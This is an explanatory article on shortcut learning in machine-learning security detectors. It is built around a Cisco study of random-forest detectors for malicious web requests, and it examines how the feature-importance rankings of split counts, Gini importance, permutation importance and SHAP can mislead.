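# Shortcut Reliance in Learned Detectors: When Lengths, Timing and Status Codes Outrank the Content

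## Detectors, the content they judge and the other fields they see

A learned detector is a program that sorts inputs into two groups, usually harmful and harmless, by a rule derived from past examples. Banks, hospitals and network operators use these programs to detect fraudulent payments, diseased lungs and malicious web requests. Shortcut reliance occurs when the rule relies on something that merely accompanied the harmful examples during development, such as the length of a message or the hospital that took a scan. The detector then scores well in the laboratory but fails where that association is absent.

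The problem is easy to follow in web traffic because every request leaves a record with many fields. Companies often route their employees' browsing through a proxy, an intermediate server that writes one log line per request. The line below is invented, but *Learning detectors of malicious web requests for intrusion detection in network traffic* (Machlica, Bartos and Sofka, 2017) used all of these fields in real logs.

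| Field | Value | Role for a detector of machine-generated domain names |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | xkqjvrtwpm.example | content |
| Path (the part of the address after the domain) | /gate/update | auxiliary |
| User agent (the name and version that the requesting program gives) | Mozilla/5.0 | auxiliary |
| Bytes sent | 412 | auxiliary |
| Bytes received | 1,530 | auxiliary |
| Duration | 38 milliseconds | auxiliary |
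| MIME type (the kind of data returned) | text/html | auxiliary |
| HTTP status (a three-digit result code) | 503, service unavailable | auxiliary |

Some malware contains a domain generation algorithm, a routine that computes long lists of domain names from a seed such as the date. Infected machines try the names one after another. The attacker needs to register only one name to send the machines instructions, while defenders would have to block the whole list, as Drichel and Meyer (2023) explain in *False Sense of Security*. A detector of such names is meant to judge the domain, so the domain is its content field. Every other recorded value that reaches the classifier is an auxiliary field. The division depends on the task. For a detector of encrypted strings hidden in web addresses, the path would also be content.

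Designers have good reason to add auxiliary fields, because domain names are ambiguous. Government bodies use strings of initials, companies drop their vowels, and one village in Wales has a name that looks randomly typed. Machlica and colleagues judged a classifier based only on domain names too imprecise to use by itself, and they added durations, byte counts, status codes and similar values as "additional support". Other designers leave such fields out. Drichel and Meyer call a detector context-less if it uses only the single domain name and context-aware if it also uses data from the surrounding network. They cite earlier studies in which context-less detectors did as well or better.

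### How a classifier learns from examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category. It uses features, which are measurable properties of the input, such as the length of the domain, the share of consonants in it or the number of bytes received. Each example used in development also has a label that gives the correct answer, here "malicious" or "harmless". Developers usually split the labelled examples at random into training data and test data. They fit the classifier to the training data, then measure its performance on the test data, which was not used in training.

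A decision tree is a classifier built from a chain of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one feature with a threshold, such as whether the client received more than 2,000 bytes. At each step, training picks the feature and threshold that best separate the labels of the examples that reached that point. Each path ends in a leaf, and a new input gets the majority label of the training examples in the leaf it reaches.

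A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree trains on its own random draw from the training data, and each question in a tree can use only a random subset of the features, so the trees make partly different mistakes. The share of trees that classify an input as malicious is the input's score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. Forests also provide estimates of how much each feature contributed, which is why importance rankings are so common in this field.

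### Counting the errors

A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless request that the detector flags. A false negative is a malicious request that it misses. The table shows the arithmetic for an example from *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* by Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in which harmless inputs outnumber malicious ones by 100 to 1. The detector catches 99% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless inputs.

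| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious requests | 99 true positives | 1 false negative |
| 10,000 harmless requests | 100 false positives | 9,900 true negatives |

Recall is the share of malicious requests that the detector flags, here 99 of 100, or 99%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are malicious, here 99 of 199, or just under 50%, so about half the alarms are false. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.66 here and stays low if either is low. Accuracy, the share of all requests classified correctly, is 99%, but it is nearly useless in this setting because a detector that never flagged anything would get 10,000 requests right, one more than this one.

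AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's scores without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags) at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. AUROC does not change when attacks become rarer, but precision falls. Arp and colleagues illustrate this with a detector whose curve looks excellent but whose precision would be too low for many security uses.

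A detector's measured accuracy also depends on whether one counts log lines or users. Machlica and colleagues point out that a detector can classify hundreds of thousands of log lines correctly and still flag many innocent users, if the true alarms come from a few infected machines and the handful of false alarms are spread across the company.

All of these measures are computed on the test data, so a signal that accompanies the label by accident in both the training and the test data will raise precision, recall and AUROC just as a sound signal would.

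### What makes a signal a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of real use. Later work usually starts from this definition, which is part of a nested classification of rules. Many possible rules do not fit the training data. Some rules fit it but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts pass both tests but fail on data that differ systematically from the training set, where only the intended solution still works.

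In a toy experiment from the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so location and shape predicted the label equally well. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the experimenters changed the positions, because it had learned location rather than shape.

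Researchers also use the term "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in public shows in Germany in the early twentieth century. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst demonstrated that the horse was responding to its trainer's involuntary body language.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives a more exact definition, which divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. In use, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core), so the spurious part adds no information about the label y once the core is known. In the training data, the two probabilities differ. In the log line example, knowing the duration as well as the domain name would improve a guess about the label in the training data, but not on live traffic. The definition is strict, since a real field may lose most of its predictive power in a new setting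 but keep some. In practice, a shortcut is a signal that predicts the label in the available data but loses most or all of its predictive power when the setting changes.

Researchers have not agreed on one formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three approaches, which define a shortcut by its failure on changed data, by its lack of a causal link to the label, or by its fragility under deliberate manipulation. These approaches can classify the same feature differently. For example, a failed lookup does not make a domain name malicious, so the causal approach would class the 503 in the log line as a shortcut even if its correlation with malware lasted for decades.

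A causal test seems too strict for a working detector. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed the machine learning literature and found very few papers that applied one. Researchers mostly objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, did not generalise, differed from what a person would use, or caused harm. Bell and Wang also give an example of a non-causal correlation worth keeping. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so a model could predict one from the other fairly well.

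A detector can perform worse on new data without relying on a shortcut. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shortcuts from domain shift in detectors of synthetic speech. Domain shift occurs when, for example, a telephone line degrades real and fake voices alike. Almost any detector will do worse on such audio, including one that has learned the right features. A shortcut is a dependence on by-products of particular production methods, such as unnatural pauses, that went together with the "fake" label only because the training collection contained few methods. Domain shift also occurs on the web. If a company's staff read sites in a language unfamiliar to the detector, they may see more false alarms even if the detector has never used an auxiliary field.

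### Three signals that raise the score alike

When adding fields improves a detector of generated domains, the gain may come from supporting evidence, from a correlation that an attacker can change at will, or from an artefact of data collection. These three look the same on a randomly chosen test set, and training tends to favour whichever is easiest to learn.

An auxiliary field is supporting evidence when its link to the label has a cause that should persist once the detector is in use. The status code can be an example. An attacker registers few of the generated names, so most lookups fail, and some proxies record a failed lookup as a 503. The attacker could break this link only by registering far more names, which would lose much of the scheme's advantage. The evidence is still partial, because people mistype addresses and browsers sometimes request non-existent names on purpose to check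 their connection. It is reasonable for a detector to count a 503 as further evidence against a strange name, but much less reasonable for it to decide on the 503 alone.

The user agent belongs to a different group because the requesting program writes it. If a malware family happens to use an outdated browser string, the correlation is real and may hold on every network until the malware's author copies a current string. Parts of the domain name have the same weakness. Drichel and Meyer found that adding "www." to the front of malicious names made a leading classifier miss about 75% of those it had previously caught. Replacing ".com" or ".net" with an ending absent from the training data allowed complete evasion. A context-less detector can therefore still rely on shortcuts, even though it has no auxiliary fields.

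Collection artefacts arise because harmful and harmless examples rarely come from the same place. Lists of generated domains are fairly easy to obtain, but full logs of the requests that used them are much harder to get. Drichel and Meyer took their malicious names from a public archive and the harmless names for training from the network of RWTH Aachen University. Some clusters of harmless names contained the university's own domain. Every malicious name was valid, but 7.64% of the harmless names were not, some because they lacked a proper ending. A classifier could get part of its score by recognising the university, which would not help a company elsewhere.

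The same field can change groups when the data change. Some researchers take their harmless names from public rankings of popular sites, all of which are registered. Most generated names are unregistered, so in the combined data a failed lookup is a nearly perfect sign of malware. A detector trained on such data would meet many harmless failures on a live network. To avoid this, Drichel and Meyer and several earlier research teams used only failed lookups for both classes, which makes the failure uninformative. To classify a status code as evidence or artefact, one has to know where both classes of data came from and what the detector is for. Arp and colleagues advise researchers to define the objective first and then check the learned correlations against it.

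Reviewers found spurious correlations in 20% of the 30 security papers they examined. The true share may be higher, because they often could not tell whether spurious correlations were present when a paper did not try to explain its model's decisions.

### Shortcuts and data leakage

Data leakage is the use, in training or evaluation, of information that would not be available when the detector makes real predictions. Like shortcuts, it produces scores that collapse in real use, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers, and sorts the errors into three groups: poor separation of training and test data, features that the model should not have had, and test data that do not represent the population of interest. One study predicted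 high blood pressure from features that included the use of drugs to treat it.

Their definition of leakage covers any spurious relationship that arises from collecting, sampling or processing the data, so it includes many shortcuts. They list a pneumonia detector that failed at other hospitals as a case of leakage, while Geirhos and colleagues present the same detector as an example of shortcut learning. Arp and colleagues treat spurious correlations and "data snooping", their term for training on information unavailable in practice, as separate pitfalls. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news collection, also discusses the two separately.

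The narrower usage is more helpful because the remedies differ. Developers can split the data again if near-identical requests from one infected machine appear in both the training and test sets, and they can delete a column that records whether an analyst later blocked the domain. A shortcut can remain after both fixes, because the field is available at prediction time and only its relation to the label has changed.

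Which fields a detector can use depends on when it has to act. A detector that reviews yesterday's log can use all eight fields of the example line. One that must decide whether to let a request through does not yet have the status code, MIME type, duration or count of received bytes, so a test score it got using those fields would be a result of leakage.

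## A ranking from a deployed system: Cisco's malicious web request detectors

Machlica and colleagues built their detectors at Cisco and ran them on the live traffic of more than 100 companies. They published a ranking of the features that each detector used most. For the detector of generated domain names, the top eight features all come from outside the domain name.

The researchers concluded that the other log fields "tend to be more discriminative" than the web address alone for detecting command-and-control traffic, the messages between infected machines and the attacker's server. Their ranking is good evidence that a detector in real use relied on auxiliary fields. It is weaker evidence that those fields carried more information than the domain name, because the system's design and the way the team prepared the training data could both have lowered the ranking of the domain features.

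### Two forests in sequence

The system looks for four kinds of malicious request: those to generated domains, command-and-control messages with encrypted strings in the web address, phishing, and click fraud, in which malware loads advertisements to earn money from fake clicks. It classifies each log line without using earlier requests or outside information such as who registered a domain.

Each detector consists of two random forests. The first uses only part of the web address to pick out suspicious log lines. The second processes only those lines, using the other log fields as well. The system raises an alarm only if the second forest also flags a line.

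The first forest in the domain detector uses 58 features of the second-level domain, the part of the name just before the ending ("xkqjvrtwpm" in the earlier example). Twenty-six describe the characters, including the length, the longest run of digits and how often consonants and vowels alternate. The other 32 measure how common the name's three-character sequences are. To calculate these, the team counted every such sequence in the million most popular domains, then sorted each new name's sequences into 16 bins from rare to common, once using single sequences and once using the average of two neighbouring ones.

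The second forest uses 290 features. These are the same 58 domain features, 116 features of the path and the query (the part of an address after a question mark), 104 features of the host name, its ending, the file name and the referrer (the address of the page that led to the request), and 12 others. Eight of those 12 are values from elsewhere in the log: duration, bytes sent, bytes received, two port numbers, the HTTP status, and the lengths of the user agent and MIME type.

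The other three detectors share a different first forest, which looks for encrypted strings using the 116 path and query features. Their second forests use 234 features, because the team left out nearly all the domain features, which it believed were informative only for generated names.

All these forests have 40 trees with paths of up to 19 questions, and each question can draw on a random third of the features. The team chose these settings by cross-validation, repeatedly training on most of the labelled data and testing on the rest. The threshold for flagging a line is half of the trees.

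In live use, a simpler forest runs first and discards about 60% of the log lines to save computing time. Its inputs include durations, byte counts and status codes, so these auxiliary fields affect the outcome before any forest examines the domain name in detail. The team set this filter to keep every malicious line in their evaluation data, but it could still discard lines from malware that was not in those data.

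### How the team trained the domain detector

The team trained the first forest on the million most popular domains as harmless examples and 51,000 generated domains as malicious ones. The malicious names came from blacklists, reports on malware run in isolation, and monitors of unusual domain lookups. On two days of traffic from 12 companies, the forest flagged 594 domains, and the team could confirm 87 of them as malicious. That gives a precision of 14.65%, or higher if any of the unconfirmed domains were also malicious.

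The design allowed for such a low figure. Cisco's patent application for the detector, *Identifying Malware Communications with DGA Generated Domains by Discriminative Learning* (Sofka, Machlica and colleagues, 2017), describes a first stage that catches almost all generated domains but also raises many false alarms. The detector doesn't stop at that stage, partly because a change in the malware's algorithm can alter the statistics of its domain names, and a detector that uses only names may then fail.

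The second forest needed full log lines, and the team had few of them. The 87 malicious domains supplied about 9,000 lines with distinct web addresses, and the other 507 flagged domains only about 1,000. The team enlarged both groups.

To get more malicious examples, Sofka and colleagues copied the malicious log lines and replaced the domain in each copy with another generated name. In one round of copying they left every other field unchanged, and in another they also deleted the path and query. This added about 18,000 artificial lines and brought the malicious set to 28,000. They list the domain swap among the patent claims, so it was more than a temporary fix.

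To get more harmless examples, the team temporarily lowered the first forest's threshold so that one tree out of 40 was enough to flag a domain. This raised the number of flagged domains outside the confirmed malicious group from 507 to 12,000, with 39,000 log lines. The team labelled all of them harmless without checking, accepting that this could reduce recall in return for fewer false alarms.

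They then retrained the second forest twice on traffic from October 2014. Each time, they added the correct alarms to the malicious examples and the rest to the harmless ones. They stopped once precision per user reached their target of 85%.

### The ranking

The team ranked features by split count, the number of times a forest's trees test a feature. These are the top ten for the domain detector's second forest.

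| Rank | Feature | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of the user agent | auxiliary |
| 2 | Duration | auxiliary |
| 3 | Share of non-letters in the path | auxiliary |
| 4 | Bytes received | auxiliary |
| 5 | Length of the query | auxiliary |
| 6 | Length of the MIME type | auxiliary |
| 7 | Bytes sent | auxiliary |
| 8 | HTTP status | auxiliary |
| 9 | Number of very common three-character sequences in the domain | content |
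| 10 | Rate of change between consonants and vowels in the domain | content |

Machlica and colleagues comment that none of the most important features concerns the second-level domain. This is true of the first eight features in their list of 15, but five of the remaining seven do concern it. The list gives the features' order without the counts, so the gap between the user agent and the best domain feature could be large or tiny.

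The researchers had reasons to expect some of these fields to be useful. They say the length features pick out empty or missing values and short user agents, which they call a common sign of an infected machine. They cite Manners (2012), *The User Agent Field*, a guide for security analysts, which argues that attackers who hide in ordinary web traffic become easier to find when their programs send unusual user agents. If that connection is stable, the user agent is supporting evidence. However, the forest receives only the length of the string, so it cannot distinguish a malicious program's short user agent from a harmless program's user agent of the same length.

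The other detectors relied on the auxiliary fields to different degrees. The next table gives the rank of the main auxiliary fields in each detector's second forest.

| Feature | Generated domains | Encrypted strings | Phishing | Click fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the user agent | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Duration | 2 | 7 | 15 | 11 |
| Bytes received | 4 | 4 | 4 | not listed |
| Length of the MIME type | 6 | 3 | 11 | 14 |
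| Bytes sent | 7 | 12 | 14 | not listed |
| HTTP status | 8 | 6 | 3 | 13 |

For the last three detectors, the content field is the web address, and a feature of the address ranks first in each. In the encrypted-string detector, that feature is path length, but auxiliary fields take five of the next six places. In the phishing detector, two measures of unusual character sequences in the path rank highest, followed by the status code. The team's causal explanation for the status code is that phishing schemes often redirect victims between pages, and redirects have their own status codes. In the click-fraud detector, no auxiliary field ranks above eighth.

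So adding auxiliary fields did not automatically make a forest rely heavily on them. All four second forests had the same log fields, and the click-fraud forest still used mostly the address. Its malicious examples were fairly uniform, though, with 35,000 log lines from 45 domains. The phishing examples were even more uniform, with 20,000 lines from ten domains. With so few sources, a forest can do well by recognising particular campaigns, whether by their addresses or by the size of their servers' replies.

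### Other explanations for the ranking

The order of the two forests explains part of the result. In live use, every line that reaches the second forest already has a domain name that looks generated, so the name is less useful there for telling malicious lines from harmless ones. The researchers similarly say that the second level makes up for information missing at the first. On this reading, the ranking shows which features help to settle the cases that the domain name could not, and a ranking for the whole system might look quite different.

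The encrypted-string detector also has a first forest that filters by content, yet path length still ranked first in its second forest. This is probably because its two forests have different tasks. The first detects whether an address contains encryption and the second classifies the request as malicious or not, so the path can help with both. In the domain detector, both forests separate generated names from ordinary ones, so the name has less left to add in the second.

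However, prior filtering alone does not seem to explain why the domain name ranks ninth. Of the 39,000 harmless lines in the initial training set, only about 1,000 belonged to domains that the first forest had flagged at its normal threshold. The other 38,000 or so entered when the team lowered the threshold, so at least half of the trees had classified their names as ordinary. The domain name therefore still carried a good deal of information for most of the harmless examples when the second forest first trained.

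The ranking may also partly reflect the use of split counts. A split on the domain near the top of a tree could sort thousands of easy lines at once, while a split on duration near the bottom could separate only the last six lines in a branch, but each would count as one use. A feature used in many small splits can therefore outrank one that does most of the sorting in a few large splits.

The domain signal is also spread across 58 features, many of which measure nearly the same thing, while duration is a single feature. At a typical split in the second forest, about 20 of the domain features would be available, and choosing one would keep the others from being counted there. Together, the domain features might well have a higher count than the user agent, but this can't be checked without the published counts. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues,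 2007) also showed in simulations that split counts tend to favour features with many distinct values, which would help durations and byte counts in particular.

Another explanation is the copied log lines. Suppose an infected machine sent a request that lasted 38 milliseconds and had an 11-character user agent. After the swapping, the training data could contain three versions of that line with different domain names but the same duration and user agent length. The malicious class would vary more in its domain names but not in its other fields, so a threshold on one of those other fields would look more reliable than it was.

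Machlica and colleagues recognised this problem for the path and query. They warn that copying a line and changing only its domain repeats the path and query, which promotes features related to them, so they deleted both in one round of copying. They describe no similar precaution for the user agent, duration, byte counts or status code. By their reasoning, the copying should have promoted those features too. This is an inference, because the paper does not compare the detector with one trained only on the original lines.

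The deletion may also have introduced an artefact. It left about a third of the malicious examples without a path or query, for a reason unrelated to malware. The third and fifth features in the ranking are the share of non-letters in the path and the length of the query, and a forest could have used either to recognise the artificial lines. The paper doesn't test for this either.

Even before the copying, the malicious lines came from only 87 domains, at roughly 100 lines each, while the harmless ones came from 12,000 domains, at about three each. Much of what the forest learned about malicious user agents could therefore have come from a few malware programs with fixed user agents. Retraining on the October 2014 traffic will have added some variety, but the paper does not report how much this changed the ranking.

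The researchers are right that the second forest used the auxiliary fields often, in hundreds or perhaps thousands of splits across its 40 trees. But their claim that those fields discriminate better than the domain needs a different kind of evidence, such as the performance of the same forest without the auxiliary fields.

### Six weeks of live traffic

In March and April 2015, the team ran the system for six weeks without retraining. The traffic included 123 billion log lines from more than 350,000 users.

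| Detector | Log lines: correct / false alarms | Precision per log line | Users: correct / false alarms | Precision per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated domains | 154,249 / 526 | 99.66% | 1,234 / 134 | 90.20% |
| Encrypted strings | 13,761 / 685 | 95.26% | 2,550 / 256 | 90.88% |
| Phishing | 19,666 / 0 | 100% | 1,102 / 0 | 100% |
| Click fraud | 20,949 / 10 | 99.95% | 78 / 6 | 92.86% |

The domain detector's precision is lower per user than per line because each infected user accounted for about 125 correctly flagged lines, while the 526 falsely flagged lines came from 134 users, or about four lines each. (The paper's text says that each false line belonged to a different user, which does not fit these counts.) A stricter threshold would have raised the precision per user to 95% but missed about a tenth of the infected users that the detector found.

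The team checked alarms by domain, using the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, page rankings and internal threat feeds. If a domain was malicious, they counted every request to it as malicious. They usually counted doubtful cases as false alarms, so the true precision may be higher than the figures in the table. They did not measure how many attacks the system missed overall, because that would have required labeling billions of lines.

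The detectors were useful. The companies' existing security product, which used blacklists and fixed patterns, had found only 23% of the users that the domain detector correctly identified and under 10% of those that the encrypted-string detector identified. The perfect score for phishing is less impressive because 60% of the phishing domains had already appeared in the training data, although with different full addresses. For click fraud, only five of the 36 domains overlapped.

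These results are also some evidence that the auxiliary signals were not shortcuts. The domain detector was trained on data up to October 2014 and still performed well five months later on a larger group of companies. A rule that depended on an accident of the training traffic would probably have done worse. But all the traffic came from the same security company's proxy logs, so a signal created by how those proxies record requests could have lasted through the test and still have failed elsewhere.

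The improvement from the first forest's 14.65% precision per domain to the full detector's 98.66% on the live traffic may not be due to the auxiliary fields alone. The second forest could also use the path and query, it learned from examples chosen to be difficult, and the team retrained it on its own mistakes. The two figures also come from different traffic, recorded 16 months apart. The researchers did not report results for a second forest with only the web address as input, which would have isolated the contribution of the other log fields.

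### What the false alarms had in common

Most of the domain detector's false alarms involved non-English domain names. The team attributed this to the harmless examples, which came from a list of popular sites whose names consist mainly of common English words. A name in another language can contain letter combinations that are rare in English, which makes it resemble a generated name. The team suggested adding separate detectors for individual languages.

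Most of the encrypted-string detector's false alarms came from non-standard encodings in paths and queries, which some sites use to send characters not allowed in a web address. Others came from unusual link-shortening services. The few false alarms for click fraud came from marketing and tracking services whose addresses resembled those in the fraudulent traffic.

Each explanation concerns the content field. The domain detector's errors look like ordinary domain shift, and a better sample of harmless names might have prevented many of them. The study therefore shows that a detector relied on auxiliary fields, but not that this reliance caused its errors.

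The unusual names do not rule out the auxiliary fields as a cause of the false alarms. An unusual name explains why a harmless request passed the first forest, but an alarm also required more than half of the trees in the second to classify the request as malicious. They might have done so for a harmless request to a foreign site because of its name, or because it also had a short user agent and a short duration. The researchers grouped the false alarms by the appearance of the address and did not trace which features produced the classifications. They also examined only the lines that the system had flagged, so the results would not include any attacks missed because of the auxiliary fields.

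### If an attacker changes the user agent

Machlica and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit the ranking. They give the example of the top feature, the length of the user agent, which malware could change by sending a different user agent. They propose either removing the feature from training or adding malicious examples with a wider range of user agents.

They also argue that such a change would usually fail, because the random selection of lines and features lets many trees reach the right answer in other ways. A changed user agent might flip the verdicts of some of the 40 trees but still leave a correct majority. If attackers did evade the forest, Cisco could retrain it with a different random seed to get different trees.

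This is plausible for a request that nearly all the trees classify as malicious, but the team did not test it, and the argument about random selection is weaker than it sounds. The forest draws a new selection of features for every question, so a feature left out of one question can appear in the next. With 100 of the 290 features available each time, the user agent's length has about a 1.5% chance of being left out of ten questions in a row. The forest also used this feature more than any other. A new random seed would produce different trees, but they would still learn from the same examples, in which the same fields separate the classes.

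The defence also assumes that attackers change one feature at a time. *Optimized Invariant Representation of Network Traffic for Detecting Unseen Malware Variants* (Bartos, Sofka and Franc, 2016), a later project involving two members of the Cisco team, examined how malware varies in practice. It measured 14 properties of web requests, including bytes sent and received, in 32 categories of malware and found that the values changed within most categories. It excluded the time between requests because malware often alters it and network delays affect it.

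Bartos and colleagues then trained a classifier on individual requests from eight malware families and tested it on malware from other categories. They called its results "very unsatisfactory" and blamed features whose values did not carry over between kinds of malware. Most of the 115 features in that test came from the web address, and the classifier was not a random forest, so the result applies only partly to the auxiliary fields in the earlier system. To address this problem, they grouped all of a user's requests to the same site and measured how the feature values varied within the group. If malware adds the same number of bytes to every request, each byte count changes but the differences between them stay the same. On the unfamiliar malware, the best version of this detector found 67% of the malicious groups at 90% precision.

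## What a feature-importance ranking measures and how it can mislead

The Cisco team ranked its features by split count, the simplest of four common measures. The others are impurity decrease, permutation importance and Shapley-value attribution. Each measures something different, so they can rank the same model's features differently.

### Four measures of importance

The split count is the number of nodes, or questions, in a forest's trees that test a given feature. It doesn't account for how many examples each node sorts or how well the node separates them.

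Impurity decrease, or Gini importance, takes both into account. The Gini impurity of a group of examples is G = 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of malicious ones. It is 0 if all the examples have the same label and 0.5 for an even mix. A node that sends a share a of its examples to the left and a share b to the right lowers the impurity by

ΔG = G(node) − a × G(left) − b × G(right)

To get a feature's importance, the software multiplies each ΔG by the share of all training examples that reach the node, adds up the results for every node that tests the feature, and averages over the trees. The result measures how much the feature helped the forest sort the training examples by label.

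Permutation importance works for any kind of model. An analyst measures the model's error on a set of examples, shuffles one feature's values among those examples, and measures the error again without retraining:

importance of feature j = error with j shuffled − error with j intact

The result shows how much the model's score depends on each example having its own value of the feature.

Shapley-value attribution explains one prediction at a time. Its best-known form is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among cooperating players. The players here are the features, and the payout is the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep this input's values and all the others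 take values from other examples. Then

share of feature j = average of [v(B plus j) − v(B)] over all orderings of the features

where B is the set of features that come before j in an ordering. The shares add up to the payout. Analysts get a ranking by averaging the absolute size of each feature's share over many inputs. The number of orderings grows so fast that software has to approximate the average, for example by sampling combinations of features, one of several methods that *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews.

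### A length with many values against a yes/no flag

Suppose a team trains a single decision tree on 400 requests, half of them malicious, using two features. The first is a flag for whether the domain name looks generated, which matches the label for 90% of the requests in each class. The second is the message length, which differs for every request and is unrelated to the label.

The tree splits on the flag first. This produces a "yes" group with 180 malicious and 20 harmless requests, and a "no" group with the reverse. All requests within a group now have the same flag value, so splitting on the flag again would not separate them. If training continues until every leaf contains only one label, the tree must separate the 20 exceptions in each group by length. When the exceptions are scattered at random along the range of lengths, this takes about 36 splits per group.

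| Measure | Flag | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Split count | 1 | about 72 |
| Impurity decrease | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Permutation importance, training data | about 0.41 | about 0.18 |
| Permutation importance, new data | about 0.32 | about 0 |

The split count ranks the length, which is useless, far ahead of the flag. Impurity decrease ranks the flag first but still gives the length 36% of the credit, because the tree used it to sort the training labels. Permutation importance also credits the length if the analyst computes it on the training data. Only on new data does it show that the length is worthless, since the tree gets about 82% of requests right whether or not the analyst shuffles the length. A tree with the flag alone would get 90% right.

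Strobl and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Each simulated data set had 120 examples and five fields, and only one field, which had two values, was related to the label. One value went with a positive label 70% of the time and the other 30%. The other four fields were pure noise, one continuous and three with 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 runs of the standard forest software, neither split counts nor Gini importance identified the informative field.

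The cause is that some fields offer more ways to split the examples than others. A field with two values allows only one split, a field with four unordered categories allows seven, and a numeric field allows one between each pair of neighbouring values. Because the tree is built by choosing the best split available, a field with more possible splits is more likely to provide a good one by chance.

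Permutation importance did better on average, with the noise fields scoring close to zero. But the scores of fields with many categories varied so much from run to run that a useless field could come first. With the software's default settings, the informative field ranked first in 96% of runs. When Strobl and colleagues weakened its link to the label to a 60/40 split, that fell to 50%, and at 55/45 to 23%, barely better than picking one of the five fields at random. They recommended a forest that samples without replacement and chooses fields by a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. This raised the three figures to 99%, 73% and 37%.

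Network data sets are much larger than 120 examples, so chance has less influence on the splits near the top of a tree, but the nodes near the bottom still contain few examples. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a correction to impurity decrease that removes its bias towards fields with many split points and adds little computing time.

### Two fields with the same signal

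Permutation importance also has a problem when fields overlap. Suppose a detector takes a majority vote of three yes/no fields: a short duration, a small reply and a generated-looking name. An analyst tests it on 1,000 requests, half of them malicious. The name is correct for all of them. Duration and reply size are both correct on 900. They disagree on the other 100, so the name decides the result, and the detector classifies every request correctly.

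| Fields shuffled | Accuracy | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Duration | 97.5% | 2.5 |
| Reply size | 97.5% | 2.5 |
| Name | 95% | 5 |
| Duration and reply size, moved as a pair | 55% | 45 |

When the analyst shuffles duration alone, reply size and name together still outvote it on 950 of the requests. The ranking puts the name first, so the detector appears to rely on content. But if duration and reply size stopped tracking the label on a new network, accuracy would fall to about 55%, even though the name would still be right every time. Shuffling the two fields as a pair reveals this drop, but adding their separate scores does not.

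SHAP also ranks the name first here, but by a smaller margin. For a malicious request on which all three fields vote "yes", the shares are 0.175 for the name and 0.1625 each for duration and reply size. SHAP shares are additive, so an analyst who suspects that two fields overlap can add their shares. Here, duration and reply size together get 65% of the credit.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, likewise concluded that scores for single features do not reveal the joint importance of a correlated pair. The most reliable check they knew of was to remove or shuffle the pair together and then retrain. Their main complaint, though, was that plain shuffling often makes correlated features look too important.

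One simulation used an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten fields, two of which were strongly correlated (0.9, where 1 is perfect). Importance rankings from random forests and neural networks placed those two above three other fields with the same weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% greater. The ranking from a linear model kept the correct order.

Hooker and Mentch attribute misleading importance scores to extrapolation. Shuffling one field of a correlated pair creates combinations that never occur, such as pregnant men in medical data. In a proxy log, it might create a two-gigabyte reply that arrived in 38 milliseconds. Nothing similar appears in the training data, so the model's output can be far off, and the resulting error counts towards the field's importance. In a further simulation, a forest gave weight to a field with no influence on the outcome, only because it was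 correlated with a field that did have influence.

So shuffling can understate the importance of overlapping fields, as in the voting example, or overstate it, depending on the model. To address this, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) proposed swapping values only between examples that are alike in their other fields, in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. Another remedy is to retrain the model without the field. Both methods avoid impossible combinations, but they measure only what a field adds to the others, so two fields with the same signal will both score low. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) calculated the correct values of this restricted measure for the ten-field simulation. Each of the two correlated fields drops from 0.1667 to 0.0332 as their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, while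 uncorrelated fields of the same weight stay near 0.17.

Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) compared the measures in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* and argued that whether a higher score for correlated fields is a bias depends on the application. In genetics, for instance, a group of correlated markers can help researchers locate the one that matters. Someone looking for shortcuts also wants to know about the whole group, since duration and reply size may both fail when the detector moves to a new network.

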